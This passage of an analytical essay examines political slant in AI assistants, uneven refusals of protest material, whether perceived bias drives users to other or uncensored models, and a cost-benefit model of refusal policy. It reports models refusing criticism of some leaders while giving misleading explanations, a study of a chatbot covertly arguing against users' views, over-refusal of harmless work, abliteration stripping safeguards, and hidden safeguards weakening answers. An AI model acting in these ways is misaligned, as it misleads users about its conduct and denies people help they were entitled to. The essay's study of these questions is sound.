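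OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show any sign of political bias. That estimate doesn't refute the studies above, because it counts every response, including recipes and computer code. If one response in 200 concerned politics, 0.01% of all responses would be 2% of the political ones. Without knowing what share of responses are political, nobody can compare OpenAI's figure with the Post's 80%.

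Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of requests that differed only in their politics, such as a request for an essay supporting Democratic healthcare policy and the same request for Republican policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two replies were equally helpful. A model that wrote three careful paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score.

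| Model | Even-handed pairs | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | – |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 9% |

The comparison wasn't quite equal, because Anthropic ran Claude with instructions to be balanced and ran GPT-5 and Gemini without any. In Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), later Claude models scored about the same, with 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6.

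Grok could score 96% and still seem left-wing to readers because the two studies measured different things. Anthropic measured, roughly, whether a model helps both sides equally well, which matters more to a user who wants help with a conservative essay. Hall and his colleagues measured what models say when the user hasn't chosen a side, which matters more to a user who asks an open question about the death penalty.

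Hall objects to companies grading their own models. He argues that a model with a slant may be unable to detect it, just as partisans rarely think themselves biased. He and his colleagues also found that models' ratings of slant often differ from those of ordinary Americans. He doubts that the public would believe the companies' grades even if they were accurate.

Anthropic had anticipated part of this objection and compared Claude's verdicts with GPT-5's. The two models agreed on 92% of individual pairs, whereas human graders agreed only 85% of the time in a similar exercise. Anthropic's test also scored two competitors slightly above Claude, which would be unexpected if the test were rigged in Claude's favor.

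AI judges can agree with one another and still make the same mistake, particularly if they learned from much the same text. Khetan and Khetan's judges came from three companies, agreed closely, and all scored a balanced reply as somewhat liberal. Sakhawat and colleagues found that models often labeled neutral news articles as left-leaning. Companies that train models to satisfy judges like these could push the models further right than they intended. Readers' ratings are the obvious check on the judges, but they are slow and expensive to collect.

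The choice of grader can also change a company's score. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders, GPT-5 and Claude, differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply only noted that the issue was complex and didn't do what the user had asked, while Claude gave such pairs a failing grade. The graders applied different standards for whether a polite evasion is fair, so neither was clearly wrong.

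Anthropic has published its prompts and grading instructions, so critics can rerun the test with human judges. It has also asked three outside organizations to review how Claude handles political conversations.

### Uneven refusals

A model can also show bias by helping some people and turning others away. In March 2026, the Oversight Board asked ten models for protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and governments in ten places. Five of the places, including Thailand and Saudi Arabia, enforce laws against criticizing the authorities, and five, including Chile and the UK, do not. The models refused 14% of the requests about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones.

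| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |

A model's overall refusal rate is a poor measure of this kind of bias. GPT-5.2 refused far more requests about the permissive places than Gemini 3 Pro did, but it treated both groups alike. Gemini 3 Pro agreed to mock almost any democratic leader but refused nearly a third of the requests about autocratic ones.

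Misleading explanations made some of the refusals worse. Claude Sonnet 4 declined all five requests for a flyer against the king of Thailand, at times explaining that it doesn't criticize any head of state. But it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. A user who saw only that explanation would wrongly believe that the model treats all heads of state the same way.

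The Oversight Board can't say why the gap arises. It may come from the models' training text, from training meant to prevent harm, or from a company's choice. The requests came from an internet address in Australia, where criticizing the Thai king is legal, yet in a few cases the models cited Thai law. Concern for the user's safety would be a reasonable motive for caution if the user were in Bangkok.

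The gap appeared only in requests for written criticism and was largest for flyers. The models declined 41% of requests for an opinion about a leader, whichever group the place belonged to, and more than 90% of requests involving violence.

OpenAI's evaluation found that political refusals were rare, while GPT-5.2 refused nearly a quarter of the Oversight Board's requests. Most of OpenAI's prompts were policy questions, and it counted a refusal as bias only if its own rules gave no valid reason for it. Refusals under a consistent rule against writing protest material might therefore not count as bias, even though a user who asked for a flyer still wouldn't get one. The Oversight Board also tested the models through cloud services with the extra filters turned off, so refusal rates could differ in the chat apps.

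One-off tests like this can't detect later policy changes. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that repeats its test about every two weeks. It asks models to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues, from gun policy to religion. Since the text is the same each time, a change in refusals must come from the model, the company's filters or chance.

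The models refused between 1.2% and 3.9% of the pages. GPT-5 refused fewer than GPT-4.1 on almost every subject, as OpenAI had announced. Two other changes were unannounced: GPT-4.1's refusals of pages about Israel rose substantially in August 2025, and GPT-5 began refusing material about medication abortion in early September. Around the same time, Texas legislators passed a bill allowing lawsuits against people who mail abortion pills. Dai and colleagues treat the timing as a lead for further investigation, since it doesn't by itself show that OpenAI reacted to the bill.

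DeepSeek often refused pages on subjects that China censors, while OpenAI's models did not. A user who downloaded a DeepSeek model because ChatGPT's politics annoyed them would trade one set of political limits for another. However, Dai and colleagues tested DeepSeek's hosted service, and a downloaded copy may refuse less.

Repeating an encyclopedia article is an unusual task, and some of the refusals have nothing to do with politics. In the first run, GPT-4.1 refused to repeat 166 pages, and length was a stated reason for 103 of the refusals. The researchers later shortened the long pages and tried again. The method is better for detecting changes in a model's behavior than for estimating how often a person asking about abortion pills would get no answer.

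### Whether a perceived slant is a bias

People who accept all these measurements can still disagree about whether the models are biased. For Hall, a question such as the death penalty has no correct answer, so a model's answer can only be compared with the judgment of its readers. On this view, if most readers, including many Democrats, see a lean to the left, the answer leans left in the only sense that matters for trust.

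A common reply is that many supposedly left-leaning answers are correct. The Decoder argues that some right-leaning positions in the Post's test conflict with the scientific consensus or with universal human rights, so balance would mean distorting the facts. A model that reports the evidence on climate change or vaccines will sound liberal to some Americans. Fulay and colleagues at MIT found in 2024 that training a model's scoring system to favor true statements was enough to give that system a modest left lean.

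Accuracy can't be the full explanation, because readers also saw a slant on questions that facts can't settle. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall deliberately chose 30 questions that depend mostly on values, and readers saw a slant on 18 of them. Accuracy could still account for a good part of the slant in tests like the Post's, which mixed questions of fact with questions of value.

Measured slant also depends on where the center is. Companies sell the same models around the world, and public healthcare, a left-wing cause in the United States, has conservative supporters in most rich countries. But the leftward lean doesn't disappear abroad. Stephanie Brandl and colleagues gave several popular models a candidate quiz from Denmark's 2022 election, and University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that the models came out at or left of the Danish center and tended to favor certain parties.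 The center also moves over time, so a model can appear to drift left without changing. For example, a model that supports birthright citizenship gives an answer that most Republicans accepted until recently.

Using public opinion as the standard has its own problems. DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 argued against the death penalty in the Post's test, although most Americans have supported it for decades. A model that sided with the majority would have argued for it, and opponents of the death penalty would not consider that neutral. Presenting both sides avoids this problem, but someone still has to decide which views to include. The blogger's version of the test included views with at least 30% support within a party. With a threshold of 10%, a balanced answer would have to argue for many more ideas that most people consider extreme.

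Neutrality can also produce foolish answers. In February 2024, someone asked Gemini whether Musk's tweeted memes or Hitler had harmed society more, and the answer was that each person must decide. Google quickly fixed that answer. Hall says a model should take a position in such a case, and he thinks developers need models that can distinguish questions of evidence from questions of value. He concedes that a neutral stance tends to favor the status quo, since it gives existing arrangements the same standing as the arguments for changing them.

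Ceren Budak, who studies digital platforms, argues in the University of Michigan School of Information's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* that companies' choices also build in values unrelated to political parties. She wants companies to disclose those values so that people know what they are using. Disclosure would let readers tell a deliberate policy from an accident of training, though it wouldn't settle which answers are fair.

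How a company worried about losing conservative users can reduce slant depends on where the slant comes from. It can add the missing arguments to an answer about school vouchers without making the answer less true, but an accurate answer about vaccines is harder to change. Hall and his colleagues plan to test questions on which the facts are clear, and he suspects that a tone of "I'll just tell you facts" may itself come across as bias. If he is right, a company could make such answers seem less slanted by softening the tone, but to go further it would have to make them vaguer or less accurate.

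## Whether perceived slant changes which assistant people use

People who see less slant in an assistant's answers say they would be a little more willing to use it. There is much less evidence on whether perceived slant changes what they do, and almost none on whether it leads anyone to use a model without safeguards.

### What people say they would do

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall tested whether perceived slant affects people's interest in using a model. They told models to take a neutral stance, which made readers see less slant. Republicans then reported more interest in using those models, an increase the researchers describe as modest. Interest also rose on average across all readers, so any loss among Democrats was smaller than the gain among everyone else. These readers had just been judging political answers, which probably made slant seem more important to them than it would to someone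 choosing an assistant for work.

A warning about bias has a similarly small effect. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held a mistaken belief about economics, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves, and had ChatGPT argue with them over three rounds. Beforehand, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favored the party they opposed. The strongest warning also suggested that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had ties to that party, and showed him with Donald Trump or Nancy Pelosi.

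People who saw the strongest warning were less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions, by 0.20 standard deviations. If the answers followed a bell curve, about 58% of the people who got no warning were more willing than the average person who got one, compared with 50% if the warning had no effect. Trust in AI chatbots fell by half as much. The warning made ChatGPT 28% less persuasive, but participants didn't disengage, and instead wrote longer messages and argued more. However, they were in the middle of a survey and had no other assistant to switch to.

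Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, came closer to ordinary use. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 people use it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot followed a secret instruction to argue against some users' views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. A control group used the same chatbot without that instruction.

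Users in the first group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less inclined to keep using it, by 0.14 points on a five-point scale. This is equivalent to one user in seven lowering their rating by a point. About 40% of the group never saw a mention of basic income. If those people were unaffected, the average drop among the rest was closer to a quarter of a point.

Their behavior showed no such change. Over the eight weeks, the group sent about four fewer messages per person than the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the researchers were paying everyone to hold at least ten conversations a week, so this doesn't prove that they would have stayed without the payment. The experiment shows only that a mild slant against a user's own view makes the product a little less attractive.

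Outside a study, most people would rarely run into such a slant. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were about elections or voting. At those rates, someone with ten conversations a week would have a broadly political one about every 12 days and one about elections or voting every four or five months. These averages include a minority who discuss politics constantly, but 56% of US adults say they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, according to Verasight's *Views on AI in elections*. Hall estimates in *AI's Political Architecture* that one in five Americans asks ChatGPT about politics.

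People can also believe an assistant is biased without having seen a biased answer. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's control group, which got no warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that ChatGPT leaned against their party. The warnings made Democrats more likely to say this, enough that the difference between the parties was no longer statistically significant. A politician's speech or a news story might therefore do more to drive users away than the assistant's answers, and a company can't fix that by retraining its model.

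### Choosing between a left-wing and a right-wing bot

When people have to choose between two openly partisan assistants, most pick the one on their own side. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, asked 293 Americans to choose one of two chatbots and use it to check eight political headlines. Both ran on GPT-5.1, but one searched only left-leaning news sites and was instructed to reflect a left-leaning view, while the other was set up the same way for the right.

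The menu listed examples of the news outlets each bot would use, without calling either bot liberal or conservative. The left-leaning bot's examples included The Guardian, MSNBC and Mother Jones, and the right-leaning bot's included Fox News, Breitbart and Newsmax. The left-leaning bot attracted 88.8% of liberals and 75.4% of moderates, and the right-leaning bot attracted 64.2% of conservatives.

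The participants chose before reading any answers, so the experiment measures the appeal of familiar news brands more than a reaction to slant. That may explain why so many moderates, and more than a third of conservatives, picked the left bot. Some of them may have trusted The Guardian more than Breitbart to get the facts right. The participants also didn't have to give up an existing assistant.

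He and colleagues offered no unslanted bot, so a conservative who would have liked a neutral one best still had to choose a slanted one. Their result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict Hall's finding that Democrats, Republicans and independents all give their highest ratings to unslanted answers.

A much larger study, *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026), includes the missing option. In it, 7,434 Americans rated answers to questions on 20 divisive issues, such as abortion and gun control. GPT-5.4 wrote some answers from one side's perspective and others with a paragraph for each side. The rest were five models' ordinary answers, and raters didn't know which model had written each answer. The study scored agreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response" from 0 to 1, and compared people on the more conservative side of each issue with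 those on the more liberal side.

| Answer | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Written for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Written for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT's ordinary answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude's ordinary answer | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini's ordinary answer | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama's ordinary answer | 0.59 | 0.70 |
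| Grok's ordinary answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |

People liked answers that favored their own side only slightly more than balanced ones, but far more than answers that favored the other side. This fits the bot experiment, in which the only alternative to a person's own side was the opposing one.

The result from Stray and colleagues fits less well with Hall's, probably because Hall's readers judged slant for themselves and could mistake agreement for neutrality, while Stray and colleagues decided in advance which side each answer took. Their method is the better guide to how tempting an agreeable assistant would be, and they interpret the gap between one-sided and balanced answers as a measure of that temptation.

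Among conservatives, GPT's ordinary answers scored 0.14 lower than answers written for their side. Balanced answers would narrow that gap by 0.08 and lower the score among liberals by only 0.03. A company worried about losing conservatives could therefore remove more than half of a partisan rival's appeal without becoming partisan itself. Balanced answers did worse on some subjects. On abortion, they lost 26% of conservatives' approval compared with answers written for their side, because many disapproved of including the other side at all. One participant wrote "There are not two sides of this coin" in response to a balanced answer on school vouchers.

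Conservatives approved of Grok's answers no more than GPT's and somewhat less than Claude's, which doesn't fit well with the idea that they prefer Grok for its answers. Grok looks politically even mainly because liberals liked it less.

### Who uses which assistant

Republicans do turn to Grok when it is easy. On X, the social network that Musk owns, users can have a post checked by replying to it and mentioning the account of either Grok or Perplexity, an AI search company. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) examined about 1.67 million such requests from February to September 2025. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true of Perplexity. These are real choices, and they are the closest match outside the laboratory to the bot experiment because both accounts are equally easy to ask.

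Grok's name seems to matter as well as its answers. In a separate experiment with 1,592 people, Renault and colleagues found that Republicans and Democrats reacted differently to Grok's fact-checks when they knew Grok had written them, but showed no such split over Perplexity's. Together with the blind ratings above, this suggests that many people choose Grok because of Musk and his politics, and might not recognize its answers as more conservative.

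ChatGPT use shows little sign of a similar divide. EMI Research Solutions, a market-research firm, reports that 29% of Republicans used it for research, compared with 26% of Democrats and 24% of independents. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived left slant of any company's in the 2025 study, so if slant were driving many Republicans away, their figure should be the lowest. But the differences are small, and the figures don't adjust for income, which was strongly related to use. No comparable breakdown for Claude seems to have been published.

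Grok's political reputation has not brought it rapid growth either. Consumer awareness of Grok has risen faster than its use, according to Morning Consult's *Grok's Awareness Is Rising Fast, But Conversion Is Not*. Active use rose by 3 points among AI users with incomes under $50,000 but fell by 7 points among those earning $100,000 or more. Morning Consult found that people use Grok more for casual conversation than for practical tasks, where ChatGPT and Gemini dominate. Someone who picks Grok for political arguments may well keep using ChatGPT for everything else.

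Perceived bias might also put people off AI altogether. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026), which draws on a Gallup panel of workers, reports that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently at work in the first quarter of 2026. At first glance, this gap suggests that Republicans are avoiding tools they consider left-wing.

But education could produce the whole gap. Suppose 40% of graduates and 20% of other workers use AI frequently, whatever their party. If half of Democrats and a quarter of Republicans are graduates, the rates are

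Democrats: (0.5 × 40%) + (0.5 × 20%) = 30%

Republicans: (0.25 × 40%) + (0.75 × 20%) = 25%

These invented shares reproduce the real gap almost exactly, even though party makes no difference to anyone's behavior.

When Bloom and Makridis adjusted for education, the real gap in AI use between Democrats and Republicans became too small to distinguish from zero. When they also compared people in the same occupations and industries, the gap reversed, with Republicans using AI slightly more. Employers often decide which tools their staff use, so this is weak evidence about which assistant people would pick for themselves. It does count against the idea that politics keeps many Republicans away from AI. Republicans were also more likely than Democrats to say their view of AI had become more positive over the past year (44% compared with 35%) in a May 2026 poll reported by Axios (2026).

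Conservatives who want a chatbot built for them can already get one, but the products are poor. Brookings gave Gab's chatbot Arya two political quizzes, asking every question three times. Arya gave conservative answers to almost everything but changed its answer on 42.5% of the questions and garbled some of the options, writing "agreeStrongly" for "Strongly agree".

Truth Search, the chatbot on Trump's network Truth Social, runs on technology from Perplexity, a mainstream AI company. It cited only a handful of outlets, all conservative, but still scored as left-leaning on both quizzes. A conservative who moved there would get answers with much the same political slant as before, though with different citations.

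There seem to be no public usage figures for Arya. Only 2% of Americans in the March Ipsos poll named a service that wasn't on the pollster's list, so a mass movement to Arya is unlikely.

### The move from ChatGPT to Claude

The largest known political switch between assistants was from ChatGPT to Claude, which also has safeguards. At the end of February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply its models to the Pentagon, just after Anthropic and the Pentagon had fallen out over limits on military use. Many users were angry with OpenAI. US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% in a day, and Claude reached first place in Apple's App Store.

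A 295% rise means almost four times as many uninstalls as the day before, but the number of people involved depends on how many normally delete the app. If one user in 1,000 deletes it on an ordinary day, the rise would bring that to about four in 1,000. The extra deletions would amount to 0.3% of users, or about 2% if that rate lasted a full week. Deleting the app also doesn't close an account, and someone who did it in anger could keep using ChatGPT in a browser or reinstall the app a week later.

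The App Store ranking can mislead for a similar reason. It reflects recent downloads, so an app that few people have can overtake one that is already on tens of millions of phones. Ipsos interviewed 2,021 adults from March 3 to 6 and asked about the past week, which included the days of the switch. ChatGPT still had about ten times as many weekly users as Claude. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports a survey, completed on February 23, of who had ever used each chatbot. The survey is useful for describing the market just before the switch, but the two polls asked different questions, so the difference between their results wouldn't show how many people moved.

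Later polls suggest that Claude kept its new users, or at least replaced any it lost. In the Epoch AI series, its weekly use rose after the first poll in early March and then held steady, and in the Edison tracker it more than doubled between February and May. But Gemini gained more percentage points in that tracker. Some of Gemini's new users may also have left ChatGPT, but part of the growth in both Claude and Gemini probably came from the general spread of AI.

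Consumer data also suggest that some people started using Claude without giving up ChatGPT. In Morning Consult's *Our Best Intel*, active use of Claude rose by 5 points among people aged 45 to 64, while use of ChatGPT held steady. Among people earning $100,000 or more, use of ChatGPT fell from about 68% to 63%, but use of Grok fell slightly more. The figures don't track individuals, so they can't show how many of the people who deleted ChatGPT in February were still using Claude in the summer.

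Anger at OpenAI was building before the Pentagon agreement. DiGiuseppe and Robison describe a "QuitGPT" movement among left-wing organizers, which grew out of political donations by AI companies and their executives. MIT Technology Review was reporting on the campaign by February 10. The people who left over the Pentagon agreement were also objecting to what the company did, and ChatGPT's answers about the death penalty or immigration had not changed from the week before.

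The episode shows that politics can make people change assistants, at least when a rival is good, free to try and easy to download. It does not support the claim that they move to models without safeguards. Anthropic filters and monitors the use of Claude, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, and in Weidener and colleagues' biology tests Anthropic's models refused far more often than others. Some users were evidently attracted to Anthropic because it had insisted on limits, which is the opposite of what critics of refusals would predict.

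### From slant to models without safeguards

No study appears to have measured whether perceived slant leads people to uncensored models. Participants in the experiments could choose only hosted assistants, and pollsters don't ask people who run a model at home what they disliked about their previous one. The case for a link therefore rests on inference, and it looks weak given most of what is known about the models.

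An uncensored model is a poor remedy for political slant. Abliteration removes a model's tendency to refuse, but it isn't designed to change the slant of the model's answers. An abliterated version of Llama would probably keep most of Llama's slant, and in Stray and colleagues' ratings, Llama's ordinary answers favored liberals almost as much as GPT's did. A conservative who switched from GPT to that version could get much the same answer about immigration. Somebody could retrain a model on conservative text, as Gab did, but a user who chose it for its slant would be looking for a conservative model, whether or not it was uncensored.

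Slant is also easier than refusals to address without switching assistants. In Törnberg and Schimmel's tests, one sentence identifying the user as a conservative Republican moved the models' answers a long way to the right. The neutrality instruction that Westwood and his colleagues tested is just as simple, and a user can save either one in an assistant's settings. But asking an assistant to stop refusing usually won't work. People annoyed by slant therefore have less need to switch than people whose requests are refused, and if they do want another model, Gemini and Grok are much easier to reach than one they have to install.

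Grok is a partial exception to this reassuring picture. In Nous Research's refusal test, it scored close to Hermes 4, a model designed to refuse very little. A Republican who moves from ChatGPT to Grok for political reasons may therefore also get fewer refusals on other subjects, without wanting them. But xAI can still monitor requests and close accounts, which nobody can do for a model running on a home computer.

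Perceived slant most plausibly pushes users toward models without safeguards when the slant is itself a refusal. If an assistant writes a flyer against one leader but refuses to write one against another, or jokes about one group but refuses to joke about another, removing its refusals would fix what the user objects to. Some people may also conclude from a few such cases that no company should control what an AI can say, and then want their own model for everything. The software developer who spoke to Michigan Public seems to hold that view. How many users share it, and how many of them came to it through political bias, is unknown.

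A company could test whether slant drives users away by giving the neutrality instruction to a random half of its customers and comparing how many in each half were still active after three months. Unlike the people in Velez and colleagues' experiment, these customers would not be paid to stay. The experiment wouldn't show where those who left went, but researchers could ask people who had installed an uncensored model whether they wanted different politics or fewer refusals.

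## What refusal policy gains and loses

A company that refuses a type of request prevents some misuse, but it also turns away people who meant no harm, and a few of them may move to a model without safeguards. Five quantities are enough for a rough comparison:

- m, the share of refused requests that are malicious;
- d, the share of refused users who move to an unsafeguarded alternative;
- k, how useful that alternative is for causing harm, where 1 means as useful as the assistant;
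- D, the harm from answering one malicious request;
- x, the extra harm from each benign user who moves.

If the assistant answers, the average harm per request is mD. If it refuses, malicious users who move still cause mdkD, and benign users who move add (1 − m)dx. Refusing therefore lowers harm when

m(1 − dk)D > (1 − m)dx

Nobody has measured most of these quantities, so this example uses invented values of d = 0.03, k = 0.6 and D = 1. It assumes 1,000 refused requests, each from a different person.

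| | m = 0.05 | m = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests | 50 | 1 |
| Harm that refusing prevents | 49.1 | 0.98 |
| Benign users who move | 28.5 | 30 |
| Displacement outweighs the benefit if x exceeds | about 1.7 | about 0.03 |

In the first column, each benign person who moves would have to add as much harm as 1.7 answered malicious requests, which is a lot for someone who wanted help with a crime novel. If one in 100 of these people later made a single malicious request at home that the assistant would have refused, x would be 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006. About one in 18 would have to do so to reach even the lower threshold.

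With these values, displacement makes refusing a net harm only when almost none of the refused requests are malicious and a fair number of the people who leave go on to do something dangerous.

### The help that benign users lose

Refusals also cost people the help they asked for, whether or not they move. If h is the value of that help to each benign user, in the same units as D, refusing is worthwhile when

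m(1 − dk)D > (1 − m)(dx + h)

Every refused benign user loses help worth h, but only 3% of them add x, so a unit of h counts about 33 times as much as a unit of x. At m = 0.001, refusing does more harm than good once h exceeds about a thousandth of D, even if displacement adds nothing. Critics who focus on displacement are therefore neglecting their better argument, that over-refusal wastes many people's time.

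The case against refusing is strongest for over-refusal because almost nobody making these requests is malicious (m is close to zero). If nobody asking how to fix a crash in their own program is an attacker, refusing prevents no harm, so any downside makes it a mistake.

The case against refusing is weakest for dangerous requests, mainly because the potential harm is so large. If helping one person make a biological weapon would do a million times as much harm as denying a biologist an answer, refusing is worthwhile even when only about one request in a million is malicious, though it may frustrate nearly everyone who is refused.

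In practice, models refuse both kinds of request. In Pasch's data, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 30% of the prompts that models had refused on ethical grounds, and many flagged prompts were presumably harmless too. A company's overall refusal rate is therefore a poor guide to whether it refuses too much. To judge that, someone would have to estimate m and D separately for malware, medicine, fiction and so on.

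### As open models improve

The calculation so far assumes that malicious users are no more likely to move than anyone else, which is probably too optimistic. The next table shows how large x must be for displacement to outweigh the benefit, keeping m at 0.05 and the share of benign users who move at 3%.

| Usefulness of the alternative (k) | If 3% of malicious users move | If 90% of malicious users move |
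|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.74 | 1.44 |
| 0.6 | 1.72 | 0.81 |
| 1.0 | 1.70 | 0.18 |

The quality of the alternative matters little if few malicious users move to it, but if most do, refusing prevents harm only as long as the alternative is worse. In the bottom right corner, refusing prevents 5 of the 50 units of harm, and a loss of help worth about 0.005 per benign user is enough to cancel that benefit. Without displacement, the loss would have to be about 0.05.

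The value of k depends heavily on the task. It was probably close to 1 for the software flaws in Amazon's report on Fable 5, since the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could find them too. For advanced biology, Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities unavailable elsewhere, which implies a low k. Anthropic has an interest in describing its model as uniquely capable, but making this claim also obliged it to block paying customers.

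For any fixed task, k rises over time. If the best open-weight models are less than a year behind, then refusing a task that only the best hosted models can do delays misuse by less than a year. The delay may still be valuable if defenders use it to repair software or prepare for an attack. Once an open-weight model can do the task, the refusal mostly burdens legitimate users, so companies should review their refusals whenever a strong open-weight model comes out.

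But k can also stay the same while the danger grows. If hosted and open-weight models improve at the same rate, the gap between them doesn't close, but both can do more harm than before. Refusals by hosted assistants can't prevent harm that an open-weight model makes possible by itself.

Anthropic already adjusts its safeguards to what each model can do. According to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, Opus 5 answers biology questions under much the same rules as the older Opus 4.8 because it is less capable than Fable 5 at novel research. Opus 5.5 is better at biology, so it has filters similar to Fable 5's and passes questions about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules to Opus 5.

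### Partial answers

The easiest remedy is to refuse less bluntly. Zheng and Hu had 480 Americans rate eight replies each, 3,840 in total. Participants read a question and imagined having a given motive for asking it. For example, they might want classic jokes to fill a coffee-table book or to rework them into something offensive. Each reply was a flat refusal, a refusal with an explanation, an offer of related help, a partial answer or a full answer.

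People liked full answers best, even when playing someone with a bad motive. Of the other replies, partial answers lowered ratings such as satisfaction and willingness to use the model again the least, by less than half as much as flat refusals did. The imagined motive had little effect on ratings overall.

The partial answers in this experiment were deliberately vague and gave no sign that anything was missing, so some of their advantage may have come from people not noticing that the model had refused them. A programmer who gets a vague answer about a security flaw could think it complete and leave the flaw in place. The closest honest alternative in the experiment was to decline openly and then offer related help, and people liked that less. Zheng and Hu didn't test partial answers with a note about what was left out.

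Partial answers could reduce d, but they don't restore much of h, since a vague answer may be no more useful to a benign user than a polite refusal. The study's participants played roles and read single replies written in advance, so it can't show whether partial answers keep real customers.

Companies that want models to give more partial answers would have to change how they train them. Zheng and Hu found that nine language models rarely gave partial answers. Reward models, the programs that score replies during training, often ranked such answers last.

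### Teaching models and filters to tell requests apart

A better remedy is to stop refusing harmless requests. Kim and Kumar (2026) found in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* that the reasoning many models now write before answering often just confirms a decision they have effectively already made, instead of helping them work out what the user wants. Their method trains a model to fully consider the harmful reading of a request and then still answer safely.

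They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many replies and learns from the score each one gets. On harmful prompts, OpenAI's moderation tool rated how harmful the reasoning and the answer were, from 0 to 1, and the two parts earned separate rewards:

reward for the reasoning = its harm rating, up to a maximum of 0.3

reward for the answer = 1 − its harm rating

If the reasoning has a harm rating of 0.5 and the answer 0.02, the rewards are 0.3 and 0.98. On harmless prompts, the model instead earned a reward for being helpful.

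Kim and Kumar had to keep the rewards separate. When they gave the whole reply one combined reward, the reasoning kept getting more harmful, even on harmless prompts, and the answers to those prompts became less helpful.

The finished model, SEAR-1.5B, scored 0.930 for safety and compliance combined on tests using harmful prompts disguised by two kinds of attack and harmless prompts that look suspicious. A model trained on the same data with a reward only for the final answer scored 0.892, and an earlier model with more than four times as many parameters scored 0.909.

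The combined score is the square root of the average of the two squared rates, so it can hide an imbalance between them. A model that stopped 93% of attacks and answered 93% of harmless prompts would score 0.93, as would one with rates of 86% and 99.5%. SEAR-1.5B is also much smaller than commercial assistants, and nobody has shown that the method works as well on a large model. The reasoning can also contain harmful details, such as the steps of a blackmail scheme. A hosted service can hide these, but anyone running an open-weight model can read them.

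Retraining the model also can't fix mistakes made by separate filters, which caused most of the complaints about Fable 5. A company has to fix those by improving the filter, as Anthropic did for biology in August.

Improvements like this may bring customers back. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests to different models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions. His business benefits when customers spread requests across models, and his users could have moved to GPT or Gemini as easily as to an open-weight model. Still, his remark is rare evidence that mistaken blocks affected which model customers chose for regular work.

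### Falling back to a weaker model

A weaker model can answer a blocked request, as Opus 4.8 did for Fable 5. Opus 5.5 has a similar fallback, and the weaker model handles the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. Users can also turn off automatic switching, so that a blocked request pauses the conversation and they can edit the message.

Fallback restores part of h, and the user no longer has to find another model. But it also gives some help to malicious users, including those who would have given up. Suppose the older fallback model is a tenth as useful for harm as the main one and answers everything. In the first example, the 50 malicious users would then cause 5 units of harm, compared with 0.9 after a flat refusal. Fallback would be worthwhile only if the 950 benign users gained more than 4.1 units in total. The fallback model therefore needs its own safeguards, and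 Opus 4.8 does block some of the requests it receives.

The filters can also react to things the user didn't write, since they check files, web pages and anything else the model reads. Anthropic charges for requests that a biology filter blocks before the model has written anything, even if the block was a mistake. It says this discourages coordinated attacks and that false alarms are rarest in such categories. It doesn't charge for security requests blocked at that stage.

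How often fallbacks happen depends on what people ask. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on roughly 8% of its tasks at launch, mostly science questions. Vals AI, another tester, found that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

Telling users about a fallback makes mistaken blocks more common. Anthropic first gave Fable 5 invisible safeguards that weakened its answers to some requests about building advanced language models. In a statement Willison (2026) reposted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the company explained that a visible safeguard has to be sturdier because people can probe it for weaknesses, while a hidden one can be narrower and make very few mistakes. In a longer version, quoted by thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and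 Mythos 5*, Anthropic warned that switching to visible safeguards would mean more false alarms for a while.

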